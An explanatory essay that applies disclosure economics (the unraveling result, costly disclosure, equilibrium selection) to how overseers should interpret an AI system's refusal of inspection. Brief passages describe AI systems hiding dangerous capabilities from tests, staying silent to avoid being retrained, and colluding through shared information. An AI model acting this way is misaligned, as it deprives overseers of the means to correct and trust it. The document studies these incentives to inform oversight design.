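# The unraveling result in disclosure economics and what an AI's silence means

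## Senders, receivers and evidence that can be checked

The unraveling result is a theorem in information economics, which studies dealings between parties who know different things. It concerns a party that holds private information, can prove it, and gains when others think well of it. Under strict conditions, such a party reveals what it knows even though no law requires it to, because its audience would take silence as a sign of the worst. Economists first worked this out for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. In their survey of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) call it the best known theory of quality disclosure, but note that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many real markets.

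The same reasoning may apply to artificial intelligence. An AI system consists of code and numbers that somebody could in principle examine, so it might be able to prove things about itself that a person couldn't prove about themselves. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asks how AI models will choose what information to reveal as they become more strategic, and lists verifiable disclosure among the economic theories likely to help. If a system could open itself to inspection but doesn't, an overseer has to decide how to interpret that.

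### The inspection example

Suppose an overseer asks AI systems to submit to inspection. Each system has a trustworthiness x, a number between 0 and 1, which the system knows and the overseer does not. Inspection reveals x. The overseer grants each system authority equal to the x it expects that system to have, and every system wants as much authority as it can get.

In the standard vocabulary, the system is the *sender*, which holds private information, and the overseer is the *receiver*, which acts on what the sender does or doesn't disclose. The sender's private information is its *type*, here x. *Silence* means the sender discloses nothing, whether by choice or because it can't.

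The receiver's *prior belief* is what it thinks about the type before any message arrives. In this example the prior is uniform, meaning that every value of x between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This makes the arithmetic easy, because the average over any range is its midpoint. With no other information, the overseer expects x to be 0.5. If it learns that x lies between 0 and 0.6, it expects 0.3.

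One common justification for granting a system exactly the authority the overseer expects it to deserve is that larger mistakes, in either direction, do more harm. If granting authority a to a system of type x causes the overseer a loss of (a − x)², the expected loss is smallest when a equals the average x. An overseer that knows nothing and grants 0.5 to every system then has an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If every system accepts inspection, the loss falls to zero.

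The systems as a group gain nothing from disclosure. Average authority is 0.5 whether all of them disclose or none do, because the average x is 0.5. Disclosure only redistributes authority. Compared with universal silence, a system with x = 0.9 gains 0.4 and a system with x = 0.2 loses 0.3. Dranove and Jin describe the same tension in markets, where consumers want information about quality and low-quality sellers would like to go undistinguished from better ones.

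This set-up is simplified so that results can be computed. Trustworthiness is surely not a single number, a system might not know its own, and nobody has good grounds for thinking the numbers are uniformly distributed. No existing inspection reveals anything like x exactly. But the set-up matches a textbook case. *Communication games between managers and market*, a set of Duke University lecture slides by Jiang, uses a manager who wants to sell a firm for as much as possible when the firm's value is uniform between 0 and 1. The arithmetic is the same here, with "authority" in place of "price".

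### What counts as an equilibrium

To predict who discloses, economists look for an *equilibrium*, a pattern of conduct in which each side does the best it can given what the other does, and the receiver's beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever that rule applies. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Here it requires the overseer to consider which types would have sent the message it received. Suppose the overseer expects systems below 0.6 to stay silent and all others to disclose. It then infers from silence that x is between 0 and 0.6, and the *value of silence*, meaning the average type it expects when the sender says nothing, is 0.3. The pattern is an equilibrium only if systems would also choose to behave that way.

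The qualification "wherever it applies" matters because Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after a message that no type was expected to send. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), one of the two papers that established the unraveling result, illustrates the problem with a salesman reporting on a product to a buyer. Suppose the buyer ignores every report and always purchases the same amount. The salesman then has no reason to say anything informative, and because the reports are uninformative, the buyer loses nothing by ignoring them. Each is responding optimally to the other, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

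This equilibrium is strange because, in the inspection example, the overseer grants 0.5 to every system, even one that inspection has just shown to be 0.9. Milgrom rules out such cases with a stricter concept, sequential equilibrium. It requires the receiver to form a conjecture consistent with any message it gets, expected or not, and then act in its own interest given that conjecture. Only one conjecture is consistent with a complete proof, so an overseer that sees an inspection result of 0.9 must conclude that the system is 0.9, even if it didn't expect the system to agree to inspection.

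### Proof, talk and costly signals

How much a receiver can learn from a message depends on what stops the sender from lying. The unraveling result requires this to be the receiver's ability to check the message.

A *verifiable disclosure* is a message whose truth the receiver can check. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), one of the two founding papers, gives the example of a seller who states a diamond's weight. Anyone with a scale can test the claim, and the seller can promise a refund if it proves wrong. A seller who states a weight but won't guarantee it is in the same position as one who says nothing.

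The sender can still be vague. In Grossman's terms, a seller whose diamond weighs one ounce tells the truth by saying that it weighs at least half an ounce, and also by saying nothing. Milgrom formally defines a report as a set of possibilities that must contain the true one. If a partial inspection could show only that x is at least 0.6, a system with x = 0.7 could prove that much, but a system with x = 0.5 could not. Silence is the vaguest report, equivalent to claiming that x lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Fraud law and disclosure law are separate subjects because a ban on lying still lets the sender choose how much of the truth to tell.

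A message is *cheap talk* if sending it takes no effort or money and nobody can check it. Grossman's example is a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." The claim is too imprecise to test, and a mediocre doctor can make it just as easily. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, cheap talk can still convey something when the sender's interests are close to the receiver's. Suppose the receiver wants to match its action to a type between 0 and 1, and the sender always wants the action to be 1/20 higher than the type. The sender can then credibly indicate which of three ranges the type falls in (below 2/15, between 2/15 and 7/15, or above 7/15), but nothing more precise.

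In the inspection example, cheap talk conveys nothing, because every system wants as much authority as possible regardless of its x. If saying "I am trustworthy" got a system more authority than saying something else, every system would say it, and the overseer would still expect an x of 0.5.

*Costly signals* are actions that anyone could take but that cost better types less. The usual example is Michael Spence's account of education, in which talented workers buy schooling to show employers their talent. Suppose that able workers are worth 10 to an employer and less able workers 0, and that a unit of education costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 2. If employers pay 10 to anyone with six units and nothing to anyone else, an able worker who gets the education gains 4. A less able worker would have to spend 12 to earn 10, so he doesn't get it. Any requirement between five and ten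 units separates the two groups, even if the education teaches nothing useful. Education is evidence of ability here because of what it costs, whereas verifiable disclosure need not cost the sender anything, because the sender cannot make a false report.

In the models that matter here, the sender learns its type first and then decides whether to disclose. In a different literature, which began with Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2009), the sender commits to a way of generating information before anyone knows what it will show, as when a company binds itself to publish a test's result whatever it is. The names are confusing because Milgrom calls the verifiable-disclosure model a "persuasion game". A sender bound in advance has no later choice about silence, so its silence can't reveal anything.

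### Where the idea came from

The background is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad, all cars sell at one price, and owners of good cars may withdraw from the market. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered what happens if those above the average can get certified instead of leaving. Using examples from labor markets, Viscusi found that the process "unravels from the top down", and Dranove and Jin credit that note with the first use of the term. Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, studied a related problem in finance, where the law may require a bidder for a company's shares to state the purpose of the purchase.

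Grossman's 1981 paper generalized that work to a seller with no competitors. Disclosure is fairly unsurprising under competition, since good sellers want to stand apart from bad ones. Grossman instead assumed a monopolist selling a new product to buyers who have no experience of it and will never return. Such a seller has a very strong temptation to mislead, but Grossman found that it still could not mislead rational buyers. He applied the same reasoning to warranties, which are useful when quality is too expensive to describe or verify. A buyer can't easily check how well a car is built but can observe whether it breaks down. A full warranty pays the whole difference in value between a working car and a broken one, so a buyer who has it doesn't need to know the car's quality. Grossman argued that buyers would treat anything less than a full warranty as an attempt to mislead them, so sellers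 of every quality end up offering the same full warranty. In Spence's signaling model, by contrast, better firms offer larger warranties and buyers infer quality from the warranty's size.

Milgrom's version, published the same year, was one of four applications of a general theory about what makes one piece of news more favorable than another. The salesman has several pieces of data about the product and may report or conceal any of them, but may not misreport them. At equilibrium, the buyer suspects that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavorable. Milgrom also had regulated firms and courtroom adversaries in mind, and those settings are closer to an AI overseer's situation than a shop is.

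Writers credit the result to different papers. Jiang says that Grossman and Milgrom proved it independently. But each cited a 1980 working paper by the other, and Milgrom described the two arguments as essentially the same. Asseyer and Weksler, in *Certification Design with Common Values*, list Viscusi's note and the takeover paper alongside Grossman's. Dranove and Jin cite the takeover paper for a different finding, that only sellers above some threshold disclose when disclosure is costly.

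### What an AI could disclose, and who decides

The most complete disclosure would be source code. Open-source game theory studies programs that read each other's code before they act. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) includes CooperateBot, a program that ignores its opponent and always cooperates. CooperateBot is simple enough that another program can read its code and prove how it will behave, so showing the code reveals its type.

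Modern AI systems are harder to read. A language model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training produces, and disclosing them falls far short of proving that the system is trustworthy. Other possible disclosures are test results and logs of what the system has done. The logs can include its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, which AISI mentions alongside code as something an AI might share. Disclosure can also be partial, and it matters who receives it. Duclaux and Formenti (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, ran experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They used cooperation to represent collusion between AI agents and found more of it when the programs could see more of each other. So information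 that reassures an overseer could also help AI systems collude if they receive it.

A single message can also mix checkable evidence with talk. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) splits an AI agent's account of its reasoning into structured claims and a short explanatory text. A machine can at least partly check a claim such as "risk is within the limit" against a numeric bound. The explanatory text is closer to cheap talk, however persuasive it sounds.

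*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models an agent that can hide a capability it has but can't fake one it lacks. Test results therefore give an overseer good evidence that a system has a skill but poor evidence that it lacks a dangerous one, because a system that hides the skill may get the same score as a system without it.

So far the sender has been the AI system itself, but its developer is a sender too, and usually holds the evidence. The developer has the weights and most of the logs, decides which test results to publish, and has commercial motives. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the work of Grossman and Milgrom to AI firms, and argues that they can have an incentive to maximize cues of trustworthiness, which keep people using the product, instead of making verifiable disclosures. The system controls only what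 it says and how far it cooperates with tests. It also faces a risk that no seller in the economic models does. AISI points out that developers can change an AI's objectives through training in response to what it does, so a system that knows this may want to avoid being modified, and that could be a reason to keep quiet.

The two senders can make different choices about disclosure. A developer might publish every result it has while the system conceals something from the tests, or a system might be willing to accept an inspection that its developer refuses. The inspection example assumes that the system makes the choice. When an overseer asks a company for a model's weights and the company declines, the company is the one withholding evidence, and what its refusal reveals about the system depends on what the company knows and why it refused.

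## Why silence is read as the worst news

Suppose five systems, with x equal to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, each decide whether to accept inspection. The overseer knows the five values but not which system has which. Accepting costs nothing, and the overseer knows that any system could accept.

If all five systems refuse inspection, the overseer expects 0.5 from each and grants each 0.5. The system with x = 1 would get 1 if inspected, so it accepts. The four that remain silent average 0.375, so the overseer now grants only that much for silence. The system with x = 0.75 would get more if inspected, so it accepts too, and the average falls again.

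| Systems still silent | Value of silence | Best silent system | Its gain from disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the system at 0 remains. It gets nothing whether it accepts or refuses inspection, and its refusal identifies it as reliably as an inspection would. This step-by-step process is the *unraveling* the result is named for. By the end, the overseer makes a *skeptical inference*, which means attributing silence to the worst type that could have stayed silent.

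The order in which systems disclose doesn't matter. The system at 0.75 would also gain by disclosing at the start, and if it discloses together with the system at 1, the average of the silent systems drops straight to 0.25 and the process ends in the same place. Each system decides only once, and the rounds are steps of reasoning that the systems and the overseer can all work through beforehand.

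A good reputation for the group doesn't protect its silent members. Suppose that 99 systems out of 100 have x = 0.9 and one has x = 0. If all of them are silent, the overseer expects 0.891 from each. A system at 0.9 still gains 0.009 by accepting inspection, so all 99 accept, and the overseer then expects 0 from a silent system. But "worst" depends on what the overseer already knows. If earlier screening has removed every system below 0.4, the overseer expects 0.4 from a silent system, which might be enough for many purposes.

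### The proof for the uniform case

When x can take any value between 0 and 1, the rounds never finish. In Jiang's example of the manager selling a firm, silence is worth 1/2 at first, then 1/4 once everyone above 1/2 has disclosed, then 1/8. After ten rounds it is worth about 0.0005, but repeated halving never reaches zero. To prove the result, we therefore have to look directly for a value of silence at which nobody wants to change their choice.

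If that value is s, a system with x above s gets more by disclosing, so it discloses, while one with x below s stays silent. The silent systems are the ones between 0 and s, and because the distribution is uniform, their average is s/2. But s is by definition the average of the silent systems, so s = s/2, which is true only when s = 0.

If the overseer grants 0.3 for silence, every system below 0.3 stays silent. Their average is 0.15, so the overseer is granting twice what it should. Any other positive grant is too high for the same reason.

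The argument doesn't depend on the uniform distribution, which only simplifies the arithmetic. The value of silence, s, must equal the average of all the types at or below s. An average can equal the largest number in a group only if all the numbers are the same, so s must be the lowest type.

The system at exactly 0 might also accept inspection. Then no system is silent, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the overseer should infer from silence. In equilibrium, the overseer must still be prepared to grant a silent system nothing, because if it would grant 0.1, every system below 0.1 would switch to silence.

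### What Grossman showed about vague statements

So far, a system could choose only full inspection or silence. Grossman's argument also covers statements that are true but vague. In the example, a seller offers apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may print any true statement on the box, or nothing.

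If the label reads "at least six apples", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a blank label means an empty box. The seller foresees this and states the highest true number. The skeptical inference applies to every vague message as well as to silence. In the inspection example, a partial inspection that certifies "x is at least 0.7" is as informative as a full one, provided that every system could have chosen any floor.

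The same reasoning works for statements that don't set a minimum. Suppose a seller says only that the quality is 3, 6 or 7. If it were 7, the seller would have said so, because buyers would pay more if they knew that than if they were unsure. The same argument then eliminates 6, leaving 3. Grossman's general proof is by contradiction. If sellers of two different qualities made the same statement, buyers would pay a price between the two values. The better seller could then get a higher price by disclosing fully, and so would do that instead.

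Grossman stressed that buyers infer from the seller's motives, rather than from past sales, that unlabeled boxes tend to be empty. This matters for AI because an overseer facing a new kind of system has no record of how honest silent systems turned out to be. In principle, the overseer doesn't need that record, but it does need to be right about the system's goals and what the system could have shown.

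Grossman wanted to know what a law requiring disclosure could add to a law against lying. Under these assumptions, a disclosure law would add nothing, because the ban on lying already leads sellers to disclose everything. The case for compulsory inspection therefore depends on at least one of these assumptions being false.

### What Milgrom meant by favorable news

Calling silence "bad news" assumes that news can be ranked, and Milgrom defined the ranking precisely. One observation is more favorable than another if it leaves the receiver with a better opinion of quality, whatever the receiver believed beforehand, unless the receiver was already certain of the quality. An opinion is better if the receiver thinks the true quality is at least as likely to exceed every given level as they would after the other observation, and strictly more likely to exceed some level. This relation is called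 first-order stochastic dominance. Anyone who prefers higher quality would rather hear the more favorable observation.

Checking every possible prior belief would be impossible, but Milgrom proved that comparing likelihood ratios is equivalent. For any two qualities, the ratio is how many times likelier an observation is under the higher quality than under the lower one. One observation is more favorable than another exactly when its ratio is larger for every such pair.

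Suppose that systems have an x of either 0.8 or 0.2, and that 90% of the better ones pass a safety test while 30% of the worse ones do. A better system is then three times as likely as a worse one to pass, and one-seventh as likely to fail (10% against 70%). If the overseer starts out thinking the two types are equally common, a pass raises its estimate of the chance that the system is a better one from 50% to 75%, and a fail lowers it to 12.5%. If the estimate starts at 1%, a pass raises it to about 3% and a fail lowers it to about 0.14%. A pass is better news than a fail whatever the starting estimate.

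Some observations can't be ranked from good news to bad. For example, perfect scores might come mostly from excellent systems and from bad ones that have seen the answers, while decent systems get good scores. Whether a perfect score is better news than a good one then depends on how common the overseer already thought cheating was. In such cases, it isn't obvious what a system would have reason to hide or what an overseer should suspect.

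Milgrom showed that when higher scores are always better news, ranges of scores can be ranked too. One range is better news than another if at least one of its ends is higher and neither is lower. Each round of unraveling therefore makes silence worse news, because the highest scorers leave the silent group, which lowers the top of its range and leaves the bottom unchanged.

### Milgrom's proof

In Milgrom's model, a buyer decides how many units to purchase and buys more when expected quality is higher. The salesman earns a commission on the quantity sold. Milgrom proved that in every sequential equilibrium, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase. His proof is shorter than the round-by-round argument, and applied to the inspection example, it goes as follows.

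Every system can prove its x, so its equilibrium report must get it at least x in authority. The overseer's expectations are correct on average, so the average authority it grants equals the average x, which is 0.5. No system can then get more than its x, so each gets exactly what it would get under full inspection. The argument works for any distribution and any kind of vague report.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. Suppose an overseer has time to read only three of a system's ten test results and sees scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The overseer should infer that the other seven scores are at most 0.7, but has no reason to assume they are all zero. Because the system could show only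 three scores, leaving out the rest is weaker evidence of bad results than refusing to show them would be.

### The assumptions

The proofs above rely on six assumptions.

- The overseer can check the evidence. Otherwise a system at 0 could simply claim to be at 1.
- Disclosure is free. In the table, the system at 0.25 gains only 0.125 by accepting inspection, so a larger cost would keep it silent.
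- The overseer knows that every system has the evidence and is able to show it. If that is in doubt, a silent system might be a good one with nothing to show.
- Every system, whatever its x, wants the overseer to think more highly of it.
- The overseer is rational, in that it works out who would choose to be silent. A credulous overseer that always granted 0.5 for silence would leave every system below 0.5 content to say nothing.
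- The overseer responds to every small change in what it expects. The 99 good systems described earlier disclosed for the sake of 0.009 each. An overseer that rounded authority to the nearest tenth would have granted them 0.9 either way.

Lists of these assumptions vary in length because authors build some of them into the set-up. Jiang's slides name only two, that disclosure is free and that the market knows the manager always has information. They also assume from the start that the price equals the expected value of the firm, which covers the assumptions about the rational buyer and the response to small changes. Milgrom acknowledged that the third assumption is extreme, because the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." To meet this assumption, an AI system under inspection would have to prove that there was nothing else to find.

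### When the overseer can only grant or deny access

The sixth assumption fails whenever the receiver has only a few options, as in many decisions about AI systems. For example, an overseer might choose only whether to approve a system for some use. Suppose the overseer grants access if its expected value of x is at least 0.4 and denies access otherwise, and that x is again uniform between 0 and 1.

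If every system is silent, the overseer expects 0.5, which is above the bar, so every system gets access. A system at 0.9 could prove its quality but would gain nothing, because it already has access. In the graded example, unraveling began because the best silent systems could gain by disclosing, but here they can't. Universal silence is therefore an equilibrium, and the overseer admits the 40% of systems below 0.4 without learning which they are.

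With a bar of 0.6, universal silence can't last. If every system stays silent, the expected x is 0.5, so the overseer denies them all, and every system above 0.6 has a reason to accept inspection. Those that stay silent then average 0.3, and the overseer denies them. The overseer makes the right decision about every system, although it never learns whether a silent one is at 0.1 or 0.5.

That conclusion holds if inspection either reveals x exactly or doesn't happen. Vague evidence leaves the overseer worse off. Suppose systems can get a certificate that x is at least 0.2, and every system above 0.2 presents one and shows nothing more. Their average is 0.6, which just meets the bar, so the overseer admits them all. Systems above 0.6 have no reason to prove more, and those below 0.2 can't get the certificate. The overseer admits 80% of systems, and half of those are below the bar.

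In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) model a receiver who chooses among a finite number of actions according to the quality it expects, and a sender who always prefers a higher action and can prove any true statement about its type. An equilibrium in which the receiver acts as if fully informed always exists. But they proved that it is the worst equilibrium for the sender on average, that a strictly better one always exists, and that each average payoff in between arises in some equilibrium. So for an access decision with a bar of 0.6, the share of systems admitted could be anything from 40% to 80%, and with a bar of 0.4, anything from 60% to 100%.

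Part of the unraveling argument still holds in their model. No type can end up with less than it would get by revealing itself completely, because it could always do that instead. This sets a minimum for each type, whereas in Milgrom's model each type gets exactly that minimum.

With three actions, the pooling can take strange forms. In an example from Shishkin and colleagues, a buyer purchases nothing if expected quality is below 1/2, buys the product if it is between 1/2 and 3/4, and buys the product with an add-on if it is higher. These choices can be read as no access, limited access and full access for an AI system. If limited access is worth 0.6 to a system and full access is worth 1, the best equilibrium for the systems gives limited access to those with quality between 0.25 and 0.75. Full access goes to those above 0.75 and to a small group between about 0.19 and 0.25, who together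 average exactly 0.75. Systems get 0.61 on average, compared with 0.4 under full disclosure.

For that to happen, a system would have to prove that its x is "either between 0.19 and 0.25 or above 0.75" without revealing which. It's hard to imagine an inspection that could certify that, so the upper end of the range is probably unattainable in cases like this. A much more realistic worry is that every system stays silent when the bar is low, since that requires no special evidence.

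The same researchers revisited Milgrom's salesman example. Milgrom let the buyer purchase any fraction of a unit, so each improvement in reputation increased sales a little. If the buyer has to purchase whole units, full disclosure is no longer the only outcome. Under some conditions, the seller can then do as well as it could by committing to a disclosure policy in advance. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can help receivers even where a fully revealing equilibrium exists, because the parties may end up in a different one.

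Finer grades of authority reduce the problem. Suppose the overseer can grant ten levels, 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9, and grants the highest level that doesn't exceed the x it expects. Full disclosure gives systems an average of 0.45. The overseer's expectations average 0.5, so pooling can't raise the average grant above 0.5. Systems can therefore gain at most 0.05 on average by withholding, compared with 0.4 in the access decision.

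### When some types would rather pass for others

The fourth assumption, that every type wants to look better, is stronger than necessary. In *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) looked for a general condition under which full disclosure is an equilibrium. They considered games, including voting and competition between firms, in which players can make public, checkable announcements before they act.

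They draw an arrow from one type to another if the first would do better by passing for the second than by being known for what it is. In the inspection example, a system at 0.3 would do better by passing for one at 0.7, but never the reverse, so every arrow points upward. The condition is that the arrows never form a cycle.

If there are finitely many types and no cycles, every vague message could have come from a type that no other possible sender wants to pass for. Hagenbach and colleagues call this a worst case type. The receiver can find one by starting with any possible sender, moving to another that would like to pass for it, and repeating until there is none. Without cycles, the search never returns to an earlier type, so it must end. If the receiver attributes the message to the worst case type, no other type gains by having been vague. In the inspection example, the worst case type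 is always the lowest x consistent with the message, as in Grossman's apple boxes.

The evidence must also be rich enough that each type can send some message a skeptical receiver would attribute to that type. For a system at 0.7, that message is "at least 0.7," which the receiver would take to mean exactly 0.7.

The arrows can also point downward. Suppose the inspection measures a dangerous capability, and every system wants to seem *less* capable to avoid restrictions. There are still no cycles, so the overseer should attribute silence to the most capable type. In practice the evidence may be the weak point, because a low test score is poor proof that a system lacks a capability.

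Cycles arise when types want to be mistaken for each other. Suppose an overseer wants to assign one kind of system to research and another to customer service, but each kind would prefer the other's job. If the overseer assumes that silent systems are research systems, the customer-service systems stay silent and get the job they want. If it assumes they are customer-service systems, the research systems do the same. The overseer therefore can't deter both kinds from staying silent by assuming that silence always comes from one of them. It might still deter both if it was unsure which kind was silent and so gave silent systems no job at all, so a cycle doesn't always rule out full disclosure.

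### Choosing among equilibria

The no-cycles condition ensures that full disclosure is *an* equilibrium, but not that the parties will reach it. The access decision discussed earlier, for example, has at least two equilibria. The difference between such equilibria often depends on what the receiver would believe after a silence or disclosure it didn't expect.

In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) argue that some of these beliefs are implausible. In their example, a centrist politician running for re-election knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing policy would be better, and can prove it or say nothing. Voters get 1 from electing the challenger with the better policy, 0 from electing the other challenger, and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent either way. If voters think each policy is equally likely to be better, they keep the incumbent, so the incumbent wants to say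 nothing in both cases.

Full disclosure is nevertheless an equilibrium. Suppose voters take silence to mean that the left-wing policy is almost certainly right. Silence then loses the election too, so the incumbent may as well tell the truth. But voters have no reason to read silence that way, because an incumbent who knew the right-wing policy was better would have the same motive to keep quiet. The incumbent could announce that silence is in its interest whatever the truth is, so voters should infer nothing from it. Gieczewski and Titova think voters ought to accept this argument.

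Under their generalization of the idea, an equilibrium fails if some group of types could announce a joint change of behavior that makes every member better off, given that the receiver correctly works out who would join. They proved that the equilibria that pass this test are the ones a greedy procedure constructs. The procedure finds the group of types that can secure the highest payoff consistent with equilibrium, using evidence that no other remaining type can produce. It sets that group aside and repeats with the types that are left. With graded authority, this reproduces unraveling. In the five-system example, the procedure first sets aside the system at 1 on its own, then the system at 0.75, and so on down.

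The criterion doesn't always favor senders. In another of the paper's examples, the sender has high or low quality and also an irrelevant trait, and revealing anything about the trait does harm. If all types stay silent, each gets about 0.71. But high-quality types can prove their quality while keeping the trait private. They then get 1, and low-quality types get 0. This lowers the average to 0.5, but high-quality types still do it because they already know their quality when they choose. A sender that could prove its trustworthiness without exposing anything else would be in the same position.

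For the access decision, however, more than one equilibrium can pass the criterion. With the five systems and a bar of 0.4, two do. In one, all are silent, all get access, and nobody can gain by changing. In the other, the top three accept inspection and only they get access. The systems at 0 and 0.25 would like everyone to announce a return to silence, but the top three have nothing to gain and so don't join. An overseer that hears the announcement from the bottom two alone expects 0.125 and denies them access. Gieczewski and Titova proved that the outcome is unique in some classes of games if different groups of types earn different payoffs. That condition can't hold when the only payoffs are access and no access. They also found that with three or more types there may be no equilibrium that passes.

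The *truth-leaning* rule of Hart, Kremer and Perry does decide the case. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019, a different Jiang from the one who wrote the slides) uses this rule, which assumes that a sender tells the whole truth whenever it loses nothing by doing so, and that the receiver takes an unexpected disclosure at face value. Hart, Kremer and Perry justify it by supposing that honesty has a very slight inherent advantage. They designed the rule for receivers who adjust smoothly, but its tie-breaking clearly affects an access decision. With x uniform and a bar of 0.4, every system above the bar now accepts inspection, because it gets access either way. The silent systems then average 0.2, and the overseer turns them away.

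When a decision is all-or-nothing, the meaning of silence can depend on what the most trustworthy systems do when they have nothing at stake. If they accept inspection anyway, refusal counts heavily against the other systems. If the overseer already admits silent systems and even a slight inconvenience deters the trustworthy ones from inspection, they will stay silent too, which makes it harder to identify the systems that have something to hide.

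## What changes when disclosure is costly

When an overseer gives more authority to systems it estimates to be more trustworthy, the most trustworthy systems gain from inspection, so a small cost won't deter them as it could in the access decision. It instead deters systems near the bottom of the trustworthiness range, so the overseer can no longer infer from silence that a system is the very worst.

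A *disclosure cost* is whatever a sender loses by disclosing, apart from any loss caused by the receiver's changed opinion of its type. In *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, Jovanovic (1982) studied such a cost for businesses disclosing quality, and Robert Verrecchia studied one for company managers in 1983. In *Discretionary Disclosure*, a set of lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper, Zhu (2015) explains that the cost there is proprietary. Information that helps investors value a firm may also help its competitors.

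### The threshold with a fixed cost

Suppose inspection costs every system the same amount c, measured in units of authority. A system of type x gets x − c if it accepts inspection and s, the value of silence, if it refuses. The *disclosure threshold*, the type above which systems disclose, is therefore s + c.

If the threshold is t, the silent systems range from 0 to t and average t/2, so s = t/2. Substituting this into t = s + c gives t = 2c and s = c. At a cost of 0.1, systems below 0.2 stay silent and the overseer grants each of them 0.1. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no system discloses and the overseer grants each of them 0.5.

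| Cost of inspection | Threshold | Value of silence | Share silent | Average spending per system | Overseer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.0007 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 80% | 0.08 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0.083 |

Zhu points out that silence becomes ambiguous once disclosure has a cost. The sender may have bad news, or good news that isn't good enough to justify the cost. At a cost of 0.1, a silent system at 0.19 gets less authority than it deserves, and a silent system at 0.01 gets more.

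The share of firms that stay silent depends on how firm values are distributed. Jiang's *Module 4* solves the same condition for normally distributed values (a bell curve). That solution implies that about 13% of firms stay silent when disclosure costs half a standard deviation of firm value, and about 68% when it costs one standard deviation.

According to Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia showed in 1990 that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure, because withholding it does the firm more harm. Suppose each system can foresee its inspection result, but the inspection is so crude that the overseer's resulting estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. A disclosure cost of 0.1 then keeps 40% of systems silent instead of 20%, because a good result raises the overseer's estimate less.

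### Why there can be too much disclosure

When disclosure costs 0.1, four in five systems disclose, so the average cost per system is 0.08. Average authority is still 0.5, because the systems that disclose average 0.6 and the silent fifth get 0.1. A system that didn't yet know its own x would expect 0.42 after the cost of disclosure, compared with 0.5 if a rule banned disclosure, so every system would favor the ban before learning its x.

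Most systems would still want the ban after learning their types, since all those below 0.6 are better off under it. A system at 0.4 pays for inspection and ends up with 0.3, when universal silence would have given it 0.5. It pays only because the better systems' disclosures have reduced the value of silence to 0.1. Making inspection cheaper can increase the waste, because more systems buy it. When the cost falls from 0.4 to 0.25, average spending rises from 0.08 to 0.125.

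Jovanovic concluded that the market produces more disclosure than is socially optimal, whether or not the information is of purely private value. He proposed a government subsidy for selling without disclosure, and his article does not support mandatory disclosure. In the inspection example, a bonus of 0.05 for silent systems would raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3. Jovanovic also urged caution because the results seem to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that sellers can't misrepresent quality. That assumption is doubtful for AI systems.

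Celik (2014), in *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient*, explains why the early models find disclosure wasteful. In those models, each consumer buys one unit whatever the seller discloses, so disclosure changes the price but not consumption. Celik's model lets consumers buy more when quality seems higher. Disclosure is still never too low when all quality levels are equally likely and all are worth buying. It can be too low if some qualities are so poor that consumers would buy none, or if low quality is much more common than high. In both cases, silence can make a product look so bad that consumers buy far too little of it.

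Unlike the buyers in the early models, an overseer makes better decisions when it knows more. At a cost of 0.1, voluntary inspection cuts its expected loss from 0.083 to 0.0007. If a unit of that loss counts the same as a unit of authority, the overseer's gain of about 0.083 only just exceeds the 0.08 that the systems give up. With this weighting, the best threshold would be about 0.63, well above the 0.2 that systems choose for themselves. Voluntary inspection would be too rare only if the overseer's losses counted more than ten times as much. They might deserve that much weight if trusting a bad system could be disastrous, so Jovanovic's conclusion doesn't settle the matter for AI.

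### When the overseer doesn't know the cost

Costs probably differ between senders, and outsiders may not know them. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, build a general theory in which each sender privately knows both its type and its cost, while the receiver knows only how the two are distributed. A sender discloses if x − c is at least s. The value of silence must therefore satisfy

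s = E[x | x < s + c],

where E means the average, taken over all the combinations of x and c that lead to silence. There is no longer a single threshold, since a sender with a higher cost needs better news before it discloses. Ronald Dye's model of senders who may have no evidence is the special case in which the cost is either zero or infinite.

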